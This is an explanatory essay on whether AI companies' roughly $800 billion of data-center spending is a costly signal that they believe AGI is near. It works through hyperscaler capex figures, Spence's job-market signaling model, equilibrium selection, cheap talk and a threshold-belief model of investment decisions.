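# AI Investment as a Costly Signal of Belief in Near-Term AGI

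## The argument from AI spending to belief in AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and some doubt that present methods lead to it at all. Someone who expects it within a few years has a short timeline. Governments, investors and rivals would like to know whether AI companies have short timelines, but they can't settle the question by asking, because a company that is raising money benefits if people believe AGI is close. Its chief executive can also predict AGI within a year, and repeat the prediction a year later, without losing anything.

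Spending looks like better evidence of belief in near-term AGI than public statements do, because data centers are expensive. Five American companies are on course for about $800 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI, and many observers conclude, rightly or not, that people who approve such sums must expect AGI soon.

A company does not hold beliefs as a person does, so "what Amazon expects" is shorthand for the probability of near-term AGI that guides the people who approve Amazon's budget. That probability is the company's conviction, and it may differ from what the company announces.

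### Who spends

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets it will use for several years, such as land, buildings, power equipment and chips. Most AI capex comes from hyperscalers, the companies that own very large data centers. The five largest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable AI models. Alphabet belongs to both groups because it builds its own frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing. That rent is an operating cost, so it doesn't count as the labs' capex. Instead, the hyperscalers record capex for the chips and buildings, which they buy partly to serve contracts such as Anthropic's with Amazon.

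In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the economists Wachter and Wachter (2026) compiled the five companies' capex from their filings and forecasts. The last column below updates their series. Its figures for four of the companies come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), which tallies the results the companies published at the end of October.

Capital expenditure, billions of dollars:

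| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast as of June | 2026, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 56 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 776–796 |

Oracle's capex was about $56 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May. That is the difference between the $32.0 billion of cash from operations that Oracle (2026) reported and its free cash flow, the cash left after capex, of minus $23.7 billion. The company's target for the current fiscal year is $90 billion to $95 billion, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* splits that sum into $70 billion of capital spending and $20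 billion to $25 billion of prepayments for components. Replacing the $56 billion with the whole target brings the five-company total to between $810 billion and $835 billion.

The table has other limitations. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so a column does not cover one calendar year exactly. The roughly $150 billion a year spent in 2022 and 2023 also paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services, as does some of today's total. Some of the money comes from customers. CNA reported that customers had prepaid about $11.4 billion of the $28.5 billion Oracle spent in the quarter to August. Companies can also change their guidance for mundane reasons. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

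Spending is still rising. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars that year. Wachter and Wachter had already estimated $1.09 trillion for all five, though none of them had issued formal guidance for 2027 at that point.

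Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, is not part of the series, but its spending is catching up with that of the smallest company in it. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion third-quarter capex went into AI. SpaceX earns its AI revenue mainly by renting capacity to developers such as Anthropic and Google. *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the company's planned capex for the next quarter. That is more than Oracle spent in its latest quarter.

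### Who reads the spending

Investors have the most direct interest in these figures, and they ask whether the money will come back, which is a narrower question than whether AGI is near. In the twelve months to September, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62 billion from $209 billion a year before. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, attributed the fall in Amazon's shares after its October results to the spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language digest of Financial Times reporting, put the largest technology companies' loss of market value at almost $900 billion. Alphabet's shares fell furthest, by 13%, and a slowdown in its search business also contributed.

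Executives answered these investors in ordinary business terms. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told them that he had "even more conviction than we already had", as Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reports, but he was referring to the revenue and cash that Amazon's cloud division would bring in. Fitzgerald's count of mentions of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was zero for both Amazon and Alphabet. Musk, by contrast, told SpaceX's investors that the company was at an inflection point in superintelligence, but Amazon's planned capex for the year is more than twice SpaceX's. Anyone who argues from spending to belief ignores what executives say or leave unsaid and considers only how much their companies spend.

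Forecasters and governments treat AI spending as possible evidence about AGI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of forecasting methods from the research organization RAND, written mainly for American policymakers. It uses a slightly less demanding definition of AGI: systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Alongside expert surveys and prediction markets, it lists a "market weight signal", the investment of the big technology companies, which it calls an implicit forecast by parties with "skin in the game". It compares this investment with the AI boom of the 1980s. The most ambitious single project of that boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, which is less than the big companies now spend in a day.

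Sarma and colleagues caution that the companies that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about AGI, so their forecasts and budgets are not independent evidence. They add that companies may also spend heavily because of rivalry, or because they have few other attractive places to invest such large sums.

A forecaster who uses capex in this way infers from the companies' spending that they believe AGI is near, and then infers from that belief when AGI will arrive. The second inference requires the companies to be well informed as well as sincere. The argument examined here concerns only the inference from spending to belief.

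### The premises

Put in order, the argument runs:

1. The spending is very large.
2. It would lose money unless AGI came soon.
3. The firms know this, and they bear the loss themselves.
4. They have no other sufficient reason to spend.

Therefore, the firms expect AGI soon.

The argument starts with the size of the spending because a small investment could have too many explanations to be good evidence of belief in AGI. A company with Alphabet's income could put a few hundred million dollars into a technology it thought unlikely to work. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the $755 billion forecast for 2026 equals about 2.4% of American GDP. Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%. The 2.4% figure is approximate because the companies report worldwide spending.

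One premise is that the investment would lose money if AGI did not come soon. Data centers would still earn rent in that case, but less than they cost. This is a stronger claim than that profits must grow to cover the investment, which Wachter and Wachter also hold. Profits might grow a great deal from AI that is useful but well short of AGI, and the premise implies that even this growth would not be enough.

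The argument infers that companies expect AGI soon from how long their hardware lasts. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to forty years. A server bought in 2026 therefore has until about 2032 to earn back its price. If AGI arrived in 2045, the building might still be standing, but the server would have been scrapped years earlier. So a company that buys servers for the sake of AGI must think there is a fair chance of AGI within those six years.

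The premise about knowledge and loss makes two claims, and the argument needs both. If the executives had simply misjudged what data centers earn, their spending would reflect that mistake, and an observer could learn nothing from it about AGI. The executives could also spend freely while thinking AGI very unlikely if they had judged correctly but customers, lenders or suppliers stood to lose the money.

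The premise about other reasons concerns only sufficient ones. A company may have other motives, such as fear of a rival, and the argument can still hold as long as those motives would not have produced the spending by themselves. If they would have, the company would build the same data centers whether or not anyone on its board expected AGI.

If all four premises are true, a firm that spent without expecting AGI would be knowingly wasting its own money. The argument relies on the unstated assumption that firms do not do this, which seems reasonable. "Expect" is also imprecise, because a company may reasonably bet on a probability well under one half if the payoff is large enough. Strictly, then, the premises support the conclusion that the firms think near-term AGI is likely enough to justify the spending, and the probability needed to justify it depends on the size of the payoff.

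### How far an action should move an observer

Few people would hold any of these premises with certainty, so it helps to have a version of the argument that works by degrees. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that a firm believes AGI is near, and the observation is that it spends:

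likelihood ratio = P(spends | believer) / P(spends | non-believer)

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose that 50 of 100 firms believe AGI is near, that 90% of these believers would build a large data center, and that 80% of the non-believers would build one for other reasons. Then 45 of the 85 firms that build are believers. Seeing a randomly chosen firm build a data center therefore raises the probability that it believes AGI is near from 50% to about 53%, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

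The result is very different if only 10% of non-believers would build. Five of them then do, and 45 of the 50 builders are believers, so seeing a firm build raises the observer's probability that it is a believer from 50% to 90%. Believers behave the same way in both cases, so showing, however convincingly, that a firm expecting AGI would spend like this does not help. The argument depends on how many firms *not* expecting AGI would do the same, and the premises about losses, who bears them and other motives are all ways of claiming that the number is small.

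The formula does not include the dollar total, so the size of an outlay matters only to the extent that it deters non-believers. An $800 billion outlay that nearly every firm in the hyperscalers' position would make is weaker evidence of belief than a $1 billion outlay that only believers would make.

How much more evidence five companies provide than one depends on how independently they decide. Suppose the observer asks whether the five share a short timeline, again starting from even odds, and gives each company a 90% chance of spending if they do and an 80% chance if they do not. If the companies decide independently, the five likelihood ratios multiply to about 1.8, and the probability of a shared short timeline rises to 64%. But these companies sell to many of the same customers and watch one another's budgets closely. If a common cause would lead all five to spend whatever they thought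 about AGI, their five decisions provide little more evidence than one, and the probability is near 53%.

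## How a costly signal works

Signaling theory is the branch of economics that studies what can stop people who lack a hidden trait from imitating those who have it. One of its founding works is a paper by the economist Michael Spence about employers and job applicants, and his example is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Spence's job market

An employer usually can't tell how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out until well after hiring. Asking doesn't help, because every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. But the employer can see characteristics such as age and education. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses "signal" only for characteristics that applicants can change, usually at a cost. Education is a signal in this sense, and its cost includes time and effort as well as fees.

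Suppose there are two kinds of workers. The less able produce 1 for the employer and the more able produce 2. An amount of education y costs a less able worker y but a more able worker only y/2, perhaps because studying comes more easily. Education doesn't affect productivity in this example, so an employer can value it only as a signal. The employer pays each applicant what it expects them to produce.

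Now suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, is more able and that everyone else is less able. It therefore pays 2 to applicants who meet the bar and 1 to the rest. Workers gain nothing from education that falls short of the bar or goes beyond it, so each of them gets either none or exactly y*. Less able workers stay away from the bar, and more able workers meet it, if

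- 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1
- 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2

Economists call these inequalities incentive constraints. Each requires that one kind of worker do better by acting as the employer expects than by copying the other kind. Both constraints hold for any bar between 1 and 2. For each of three bars, the table shows what workers who meet it keep after the cost of education. A worker who does not meet the bar keeps 1.

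| Bar y* | Less able worker keeps | More able worker keeps | Who meets the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | only the more able |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | nobody |

With a bar of 1.5, every educated worker the employer hires produces 2 and every uneducated worker produces 1. This confirms the employer's belief, so it keeps paying the same wages, and the workers keep making the same choices. With a bar of 0.8, the employer would pay everyone 2, discover that some of them produced only 1, and have to revise its belief.

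This sorting can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are less able and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Once signaling starts, the less able get 1, and the more able keep less than 1.5 after education costs because the bar is above 1. A more able worker can't escape this alone, because anyone who skips education gets 1. The more able can still gain from signaling if they are a minority. When they make up 10% of workers, the average wage without signaling is only 1.1, so they are better off keeping 1.25.

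### Why the size of the cost is not enough

Suppose instead that education costs both kinds of workers y. The less able still choose not to meet the bar only if it is above 1, but the more able now meet it only if it is below 1, so no bar satisfies both conditions. Everyone meets a bar below 1, nobody meets a bar above 1, and at exactly 1 both kinds are indifferent.

Making education more expensive for everyone does not help. If each unit cost every worker 1,000, they would all meet a bar below 0.001 and all ignore a higher one. Spence also gives the general case, in which a unit of education costs the less able a₁ and the more able a₂. A bar separates them if

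1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂

and no number lies in that range when a₁ and a₂ are equal. In words, meeting the bar must cost the less able more than the resulting pay rise and cost the more able less than it. Whether a signal is expensive enough therefore depends on the reward. If the pay rise were 10 instead of 1, the less able would happily meet a bar of 1.5, and the employer would need a bar between 10 and 20 to separate the two kinds.

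The same logic applies beyond education. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the theory, gives the examples of a manufacturer that offers a warranty and a deer that grows extra large antlers. A warranty costs more to a manufacturer whose products often break, and large antlers are a greater burden to a weak deer than to a strong one.

A signal can work even when it costs every sender the same, as long as some senders gain more from the response. Sobel makes this point about advertising, where a firm may inform customers simply by "burning money". Suppose a good coffee roaster and a bad one can buy the same advertisement, which persuades people to try their coffee. The advertisement is worth 10 to the good roaster, because its customers come back, but only 4 to the bad roaster, because its customers buy once. If the advertisement costs 7, only the good roaster will buy it. Customers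 can then infer from the expense that the coffee is good, even if the advertisement contains no information about coffee.

A signal may also bring benefits that don't depend on what the audience believes. Spence gives the enjoyment of education as an example and adds it to the wage. If meeting the bar of 1.5 gave any worker an extra 0.6, a less able worker who met it would be left with 1.1, more than the 1 they would get by not meeting it, so the bar would no longer keep the less able out. A bar of 1.7 would keep them out, since meeting it would leave them with only 0.9. But if the benefit grew with the amount of education at least as fast as their costs did, no bar would be high enough. Spence similarly concludes that if education raises productivity too much relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop being a signal.

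Finally, a signal of the right size has to be available. Spence considers a case in which education comes only in lumps of one or three units. One unit is too little to deter less able workers, and three are too much for more able workers to find worthwhile. Employers then can't use education to tell the workers apart, even though it costs the more able half as much.

### Separating, pooling and partly pooling equilibria

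In the general theory, the sender has private information, and the receiver observes the sender's signal and responds. The sender's type is the private information the receiver wants, such as the worker's ability in Spence's example. The receiver starts with a probability for each type and revises these probabilities after seeing the signal. The outcome is an equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing its own behavior and the receiver's beliefs fit what senders actually do.

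In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type exactly, as in Spence's market with a bar of 1.5. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing from it.

The same market can produce either equilibrium. Suppose the bar is still 1.5 and half the workers are less able. This time the employer thinks that half the applicants below the bar are more able, so it pays them the average wage of 1.5 and pays 2 to those who meet the bar. A more able worker would keep 1.25 with education and 1.5 without, so nobody gets any. The employer never meets an educated applicant, and nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs. The only difference from the separating equilibrium is what the employer thinks of people without education.

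Workers can also pool on an expensive action, meaning that they all take it and it conveys no information about their ability. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is less able and pays them 1, but treats those with 0.4 or more as the usual mix of more and less able workers and pays them 1.5. After paying for 0.4 units, less able workers keep 1.1 and more able workers keep 1.3, so they all meet the requirement. It can persist because any worker who stopped meeting it would be worse off. Spence points out that this kind of equilibrium does not require education costs to differ between more and less able workers.

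Partly pooling (or semi-separating) equilibria fall between these extremes. In them, a signal changes the receiver's belief but leaves some uncertainty. Suppose there are 100 more able and 100 less able workers, the bar is 0.8, and all of the more able meet it, along with 25 of the less able. The educated workers produce 1.8 on average, so the employer pays them 1.8. A less able worker keeps 1 either way, since meeting the bar leaves 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, and so has no reason to switch. The more able keep 1.4, so they prefer to meet the bar. Seeing that an applicant is educated raises the employer's estimate of the probability that the applicant is more able from 50% to 80%.

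If all of the more able but only a quarter of the less able send the signal, the likelihood ratio is 4. In a pooling equilibrium the ratio is 1. In a separating equilibrium the less able never send the signal, so the ratio is infinite.

### The single-crossing condition

With only two types it is easy to check each incentive constraint, but senders often differ by degrees. Economists then usually rely on the single-crossing condition, which requires the signal to be relatively cheaper, or more rewarding, for higher types at every level. Suppose U(t, s, a) is what a sender of type t gets from sending signal s and receiving response a. Sobel's version of the condition says that for any larger signal s′ and any response a′,

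if U(t, s′, a′) ≥ U(t, s, a), then U(t′, s′, a′) > U(t′, s, a) for every higher type t′.

Under the single-crossing condition, if a sender is willing to send more of the signal in return for a better response, every sender of a higher type is eager to do so. The name comes from a graph with education on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. Each worker has curves that join the combinations of education and pay he finds equally good. A less able worker needs 1 more in pay to accept one more unit of education, while a more able worker needs only 0.5. The less able worker's curves are always steeper, so any one of them can cross a given curve of the more able worker only once.

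When single crossing holds, a higher type never sends a smaller signal than a lower type in equilibrium. The two types may still send the same signal, as workers do in Spence's pooling equilibria, so single crossing makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The single-crossing condition can also fail. In *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, Chen, Ishida and Suen (2021) studied senders whose indifference curves cross twice. They found that types below a threshold reveal themselves, while types above it pool in pairs. The signal first rises with type and then falls, so a receiver would be wrong to assume that the largest signal came from the highest type.

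### Choosing among the equilibria

In Spence's example, every bar between 1 and 2 gives a separating equilibrium, and there are also many pooling equilibria. There are so many because an equilibrium places almost no restriction on how the receiver interprets signals that nobody sends. With a bar of 1.5, no applicant has 1.2 units of education, so the employer can keep believing that such an applicant would be less able. That belief deters anyone from getting 1.2 units.

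In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), the economists Cho and Kreps proposed limits on such beliefs. The best known is the intuitive criterion. When an unexpected signal arrives, the receiver should rule out the types that could not have gained from sending it even if it drew the most favorable response, unless that would rule out every type.

Suppose the bar is 1.5 units of education and an applicant has 1.2. The most the employer could pay is 2. At that wage, a less able worker would keep 0.8, which is worse than the 1 available without any education. A more able worker would keep 1.4, which is better than the 1.25 from meeting the bar. Only a more able worker could gain by stopping at 1.2, so the employer should pay this applicant 2. But once more able workers realize this, they will stop at 1.2, and the equilibrium with a bar of 1.5 will no longer hold.

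The same reasoning eliminates every bar above 1. At a bar of exactly 1, the less able are indifferent between meeting it and not, and choose not to, while the more able spend just enough to distinguish themselves. This is the separating equilibrium with the least spending, also called the Riley outcome.

The criterion also eliminates pooling. Suppose that nobody has any education and everyone earns 1.5. An applicant with 0.6 units could keep at most 1.4 if less able, but could keep 1.7 if more able. Only a more able applicant could gain from the education, so the employer should again conclude that the applicant is more able, and more able workers will break away from the pool. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lecture notes *Lecture 3*, describes the idea as an implicit speech by the sender: you should believe I am one of the types that could gain from this, because otherwise I would have had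 no reason to do it.

This argument singles out one equilibrium only when there are two types. Suppose a third, still more able type produces 3. A less able worker might now send an unexpected signal in the hope of earning 3, so the employer needs to see a larger signal to rule that worker out. A middle-type worker who sent this larger signal could count on only 2, which may not cover its cost. A stricter rule, D1, attributes an unexpected signal to the type that would gain from it under the widest range of employer responses. Wolitzky notes that D1 selects the least-cost separating equilibrium for any number of types.

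It is less clear that real markets end up there. One objection, which Wolitzky calls the Stiglitz critique, is that if senders can make such speeches, the model should include the speeches and the conclusions people draw from them. Sobel worries instead that the prediction does not depend on how common each type is. Suppose one worker in a thousand is less able. If everyone pooled, the employer would pay each worker 1.999. The intuitive criterion still predicts that the more able will pay for one unit of education and keep 1.5, so 999 workers give up a quarter of their income to distinguish themselves from one other person. Sobel reasonably thinks that pooling may be more plausible in such a case. The criterion is best treated as a reason to expect separation when a cheap way to separate exists, and an observer who relies on it should still check whether the types act differently.

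### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Formally, each party's payoff depends on the sender's type and the receiver's response, but not on the message.

People don't need costly signals when they can prove their claims directly. Sobel uses the example of a pianist, who can prove a certain level of skill by playing. If a piano is available, the best pianists will play. The best of those who remain silent then have a reason to play too, since listeners would otherwise assume they were average for the silent group. This continues until silence implies a lack of skill, and listeners have learned how skilled everyone is.

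Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages and the senders, knowing this, say anything. An informative equilibrium may also exist, depending on how closely the two parties' interests align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out this relationship for a sender who knows a quantity and a receiver who must act on it.

Their result is easiest to see with a public project. An official knows how much money the project needs. The minister who sets the budget knows only that the figure is between $0 and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The minister wants the budget to match the need exactly, while the official wants $10 million more than the need. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one they want.

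The official can't credibly report an exact figure. If the minister believed exact figures, an official whose project needed $40 million would ask for $50 million, and the minister would soon learn to discount the requests. But a vague report can be credible. Suppose the official says only whether the project needs less or more than $30 million, and the minister budgets the midpoint of the range, $15 million or $65 million. An official whose project needs $20 million would like $30 million. Telling the truth produces a budget $15 million smaller than the official wants, but exaggerating produces one $35 million larger, so the official tells the truth.

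The dividing line has to be at $30 million. An official whose project needs exactly that amount wants $40 million, which is halfway between the two budgets, and so is indifferent between the two reports. Anyone with a greater need prefers the larger budget and anyone with a smaller need prefers the smaller one. The same calculation for other biases shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the official's bias. This limits how many ranges fit between $0 and $100 million:

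| Official's bias, $ million | Largest number of distinct reports the minister can believe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general conditions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. With some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' interests become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

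The minister can learn from what the official says because the official does not want an unlimited budget, and too much exaggeration would produce a budget larger than the official wants. Many senders have no such limit. A job applicant wants higher pay whatever his ability, and a borrower wants a lower interest rate whether or not he can repay the loan. If a statement reliably raised pay, applicants of every type would make it, and employers would learn nothing from it. Sobel states the general rule that when all types rank the receiver's responses in the same way, cheap talk cannot change what the receiver does. Repeating the claim or making it more forcefully doesn't help, since a sender of any type can do that too.

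When a sender would gain from being believed whether or not the claim is true, a receiver should give the bare claim no weight. The claim may still be true, since truthful senders make it too, but the receiver has no way to tell them from the others.

The rule still allows some informative statements by interested parties. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh on senders who know about several things. An art dealer who wants a high price for each of two paintings can't credibly call either one excellent, but under certain conditions he can credibly say which is better, because praising one lowers the price of the other. A sender who deals with the same audience repeatedly may also have a reputation to protect. Spence left this out of his model by considering only people who enter the job market too rarely to build one. Where reputation matters, a false claim can hurt the sender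 later, but only if the audience finds out it was false.

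## When the hidden trait is a belief about AGI

Here the hidden trait is a firm's belief that AGI is near, and investment is the action that may reveal it. In Spence's market, education was easier for more able workers, whereas a data center costs a firm the same whatever it believes about AGI. But a firm that expects AGI soon also expects to earn more from the data center. That difference in expected earnings can separate believers from skeptics, just as repeat customers separated the good coffee roaster from the bad one.

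### The threshold belief

Suppose a firm can spend C on a data center. If AGI arrives by a stated date, such as the end of the servers' useful lives, the data center returns E, the early payoff. Otherwise, it returns L, the late payoff, which the firm earns by renting out the servers for ordinary work. The firm may also gain an audience benefit, B, in funding, staff or share price, if people who see the investment conclude that the firm expects AGI by that date.

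A firm with conviction p expects E with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, so it invests if

pE + (1 − p)L + B ≥ C

Solving for p gives the threshold belief, the lowest conviction at which the investment is worth making:

p* = (C − B − L) / (E − L)

The formula assumes that the data center is worth more if AGI comes early. If early AGI made it worth less, a short timeline would be a reason not to build.

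As a base case, let C be 100, E 400, L 20 and B 0, in billions of dollars. Then p* is 80/380, or about 21%. The firm risks losing $80 billion to gain $300 billion, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is about 21%.

Now compare a skeptic, whose conviction is 5%, with a believer, whose conviction is 50%. The incentive constraints are

- skeptic: 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 20 = 39, which is less than 100
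- believer: 0.50 × 400 + 0.50 × 20 = 210, which is more than 100

The skeptic would lose 61 on average by copying the believer, and the believer would give up an expected profit of 110 by copying the skeptic. Only the believer invests, so an observer who knows the payoffs can tell the two apart. If q is the skeptic's conviction and r the believer's, the general form of the two constraints is

qE + (1 − q)L + B < C ≤ rE + (1 − r)L + B

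which is the same as saying that p* lies above q and no higher than r. The single-crossing condition holds because each extra percentage point of conviction adds 3.8 to the expected return. If the investment is worthwhile for one firm, it is worthwhile for every firm with more conviction.

The payoffs in the formula are present values, so a long delay before the money arrives can raise the threshold considerably. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require a real return of 15% a year. At that rate, payoffs of 400 and 20 that arrived after six years would be worth about 173 and 9 today, and the threshold would be 56% instead of 21%.

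The size of the investment may not affect the threshold. A data center that costs twice as much and returns twice as much in either case has C = 200, E = 800 and L = 40, and its threshold is still 21%. A bigger project requires more conviction only if the additional spending earns a lower return than the spending before it. Suppose a second block of 100 would return 300 if AGI came early and 10 if it did not. The threshold for that block is 90/290, or 31%, so a firm that builds only the first block believes the probability of early AGI is between 21% and 31%. An observer can therefore infer more about a firm's conviction from the last part of its budget than from the total.

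In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the venture capitalist David Cahn inferred from AI spending that much of the industry believed in AGI. He argued that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade, though he thought Microsoft and Amazon were more interested in selling the AI they already had. He also imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that depends on total data center capex, and contrasted it with a probability based on what scientists think. In his view the two were diverging, because spending was rising while prominent researchers were pushing back their AGI timelines.

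The model's closest equivalent to a market-implied probability is p*, but nobody can calculate it from capex alone. If firms came to expect larger payoffs from AI, they would spend more even if they had not changed their view of when AGI would arrive. This might be why the gap that Cahn described opened.

### A lower bound on conviction

Investing shows only that a firm's conviction is at least p*. In the base case, a firm with 25% conviction expects to receive 0.25 × 400 + 0.75 × 20 = 115 for its 100, so it builds, even though it thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will not come in time and it will lose 80. Its chief executive could tell an interviewer that AGI was unlikely this decade without contradicting the firm's budget.

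The mix of firms determines how far an investing firm's conviction is likely to exceed p*. Suppose that of 100 firms, 60 have a conviction of 5%, 30 of 25% and 10 of 50%, for an average of 15.5%. The 40 firms in the last two groups invest, and their average conviction is about 31%. Seeing a firm invest therefore doubles an observer's estimate of its conviction. But three quarters of the investing firms think AGI by the stated date is unlikely, and the rest think the chances are even.

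In this example, every firm that stays out has a conviction of 5%. In practice, inaction is harder to interpret, because a firm that believes in AGI might still refuse to build it, for example out of fear of what it would do.

### When the prize is very large

The threshold p* falls as the early payoff E rises. If E is 4,000 instead of 400, p* is 80/3,980, or 2%. The skeptic, who puts the probability at 5%, now expects to receive 219 for an outlay of 100, so it builds too. The table shows each firm's expected profit or loss for four values of E, with the other figures as in the base case.

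| Early payoff E | Threshold p* | Skeptic (5%) | Believer (50%) | Who invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 62% | −73.5 | −15 | neither |
| 400 | 21% | −61 | +110 | only the believer |
| 1,000 | 8% | −31 | +410 | only the believer |
| 4,000 | 2% | +119 | +1,910 | both |

The investment separates these two firms only if E is at least 180 and less than 1,620. Below that range, investing isn't worthwhile even for the believer, and above it, investing is worthwhile for the skeptic too. A higher late payoff also lowers the threshold, but it does so by reducing what the firm stands to lose.

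Some AI executives describe prizes this large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working much faster than people. Wachter and Wachter treat this as the equivalent of 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion. A firm that kept 1% of that sum for eight years would receive about $4 trillion before discounting. Someone who found this credible might put $100 billion into a data center even if they thought AGI was very unlikely within the decade. The more valuable a firm thinks AGI would be, the less its spending reveals about when it expects AGI.

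Business Today (2025) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, put the chance of reaching AGI with current technology at between 0% and 1%. A firm with a conviction of 1% would build only if E were at least 8,020, about eighty times the cost, and a firm with a conviction of zero would not build however large the prize.

E also has to be what the firm expects to keep, which may be much less than AGI is worth to the world. In *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, the blogger sergey multiplied five probabilities and got a 2% chance that the investment would pay off. One of the five was a 20% chance that governments would let investors keep enough of the gains. The blogger concludes that the bet still has a positive expected value if AGI is worth many times today's world economy, but asks how much of their own money readers would put into a bet with those odds.

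The model assumes that a firm cares only about its average return, which is fair to object to. Wachter and Wachter think the large technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to their spending, and such a firm would weigh losses more heavily than gains. If it counts every dollar lost as two, it behaves in the base case as if it were staking 160 to win 300, and the threshold rises from 21% to 35%. With the larger prize, it behaves as if it were staking 160 to win 3,900, and the threshold rises only from 2% to 4%. Caution therefore makes the base-case investment a stronger signal of belief, but does little to deter a skeptic when the prize is very large.

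In Wachter and Wachter's model, a small chance of a large "boom" can lead firms to spend as much as a larger chance of a smaller one. A boom is a jump in the AI sector's productivity and need not involve AGI. When the annual probability of a boom that multiplies productivity by 2.7 rises from zero to 50%, the firms want about 1.8 times as much capital. By the same formula, they would want the same amount if they instead expected a 13% chance of a tenfold boom or a 2% chance of a hundredfold boom.

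A firm's early payoff also depends on its rivals. Wachter and Wachter point out that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, firms may invest as if they will each capture a share so large that the shares add up to more than the whole market. Such a firm might be overestimating its own prospects while holding a quite ordinary view of AGI.

### Investing without an audience

In the base case the audience benefit is zero, so outsiders don't influence the firm's decision. The believer would build the same data center in secret. Its choice still reveals its belief to anyone who finds out, even though the firm did not mean to send a message.

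Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. The observer assumes that people choose what they think is best for them, and works back from the choice to what they must want or believe. Wachter and Wachter use this method to calculate that, if the companies' investments are to at least break even, their managers must believe AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the managers care if anyone notices their investments.

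In strategic signaling, the sender acts partly for the effect on the audience. Education in Spence's example is a pure case, since no worker would study if employers couldn't see it. An AI firm could build a data center partly for its returns and partly for the audience. A firm with a conviction of 20% expects 96 from the data center, which is too little to justify building it for the returns alone. If the audience benefit is 10, the firm expects 106 and builds. This benefit lowers the threshold for building from 21% to 18%, so firms between the two build because of the audience, while firms above 21% would have built anyway.

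An observer needs less signaling theory when firms gain nothing from how an audience reads their investment. Each firm then has a best choice that doesn't depend on what others would conclude from it. This rules out a pooling equilibrium in which the believer stays out because the audience would misread the investment, and the observer doesn't need the intuitive criterion to choose among equilibria. The believer also invests nothing extra to set itself apart, unlike Spence's more able workers.

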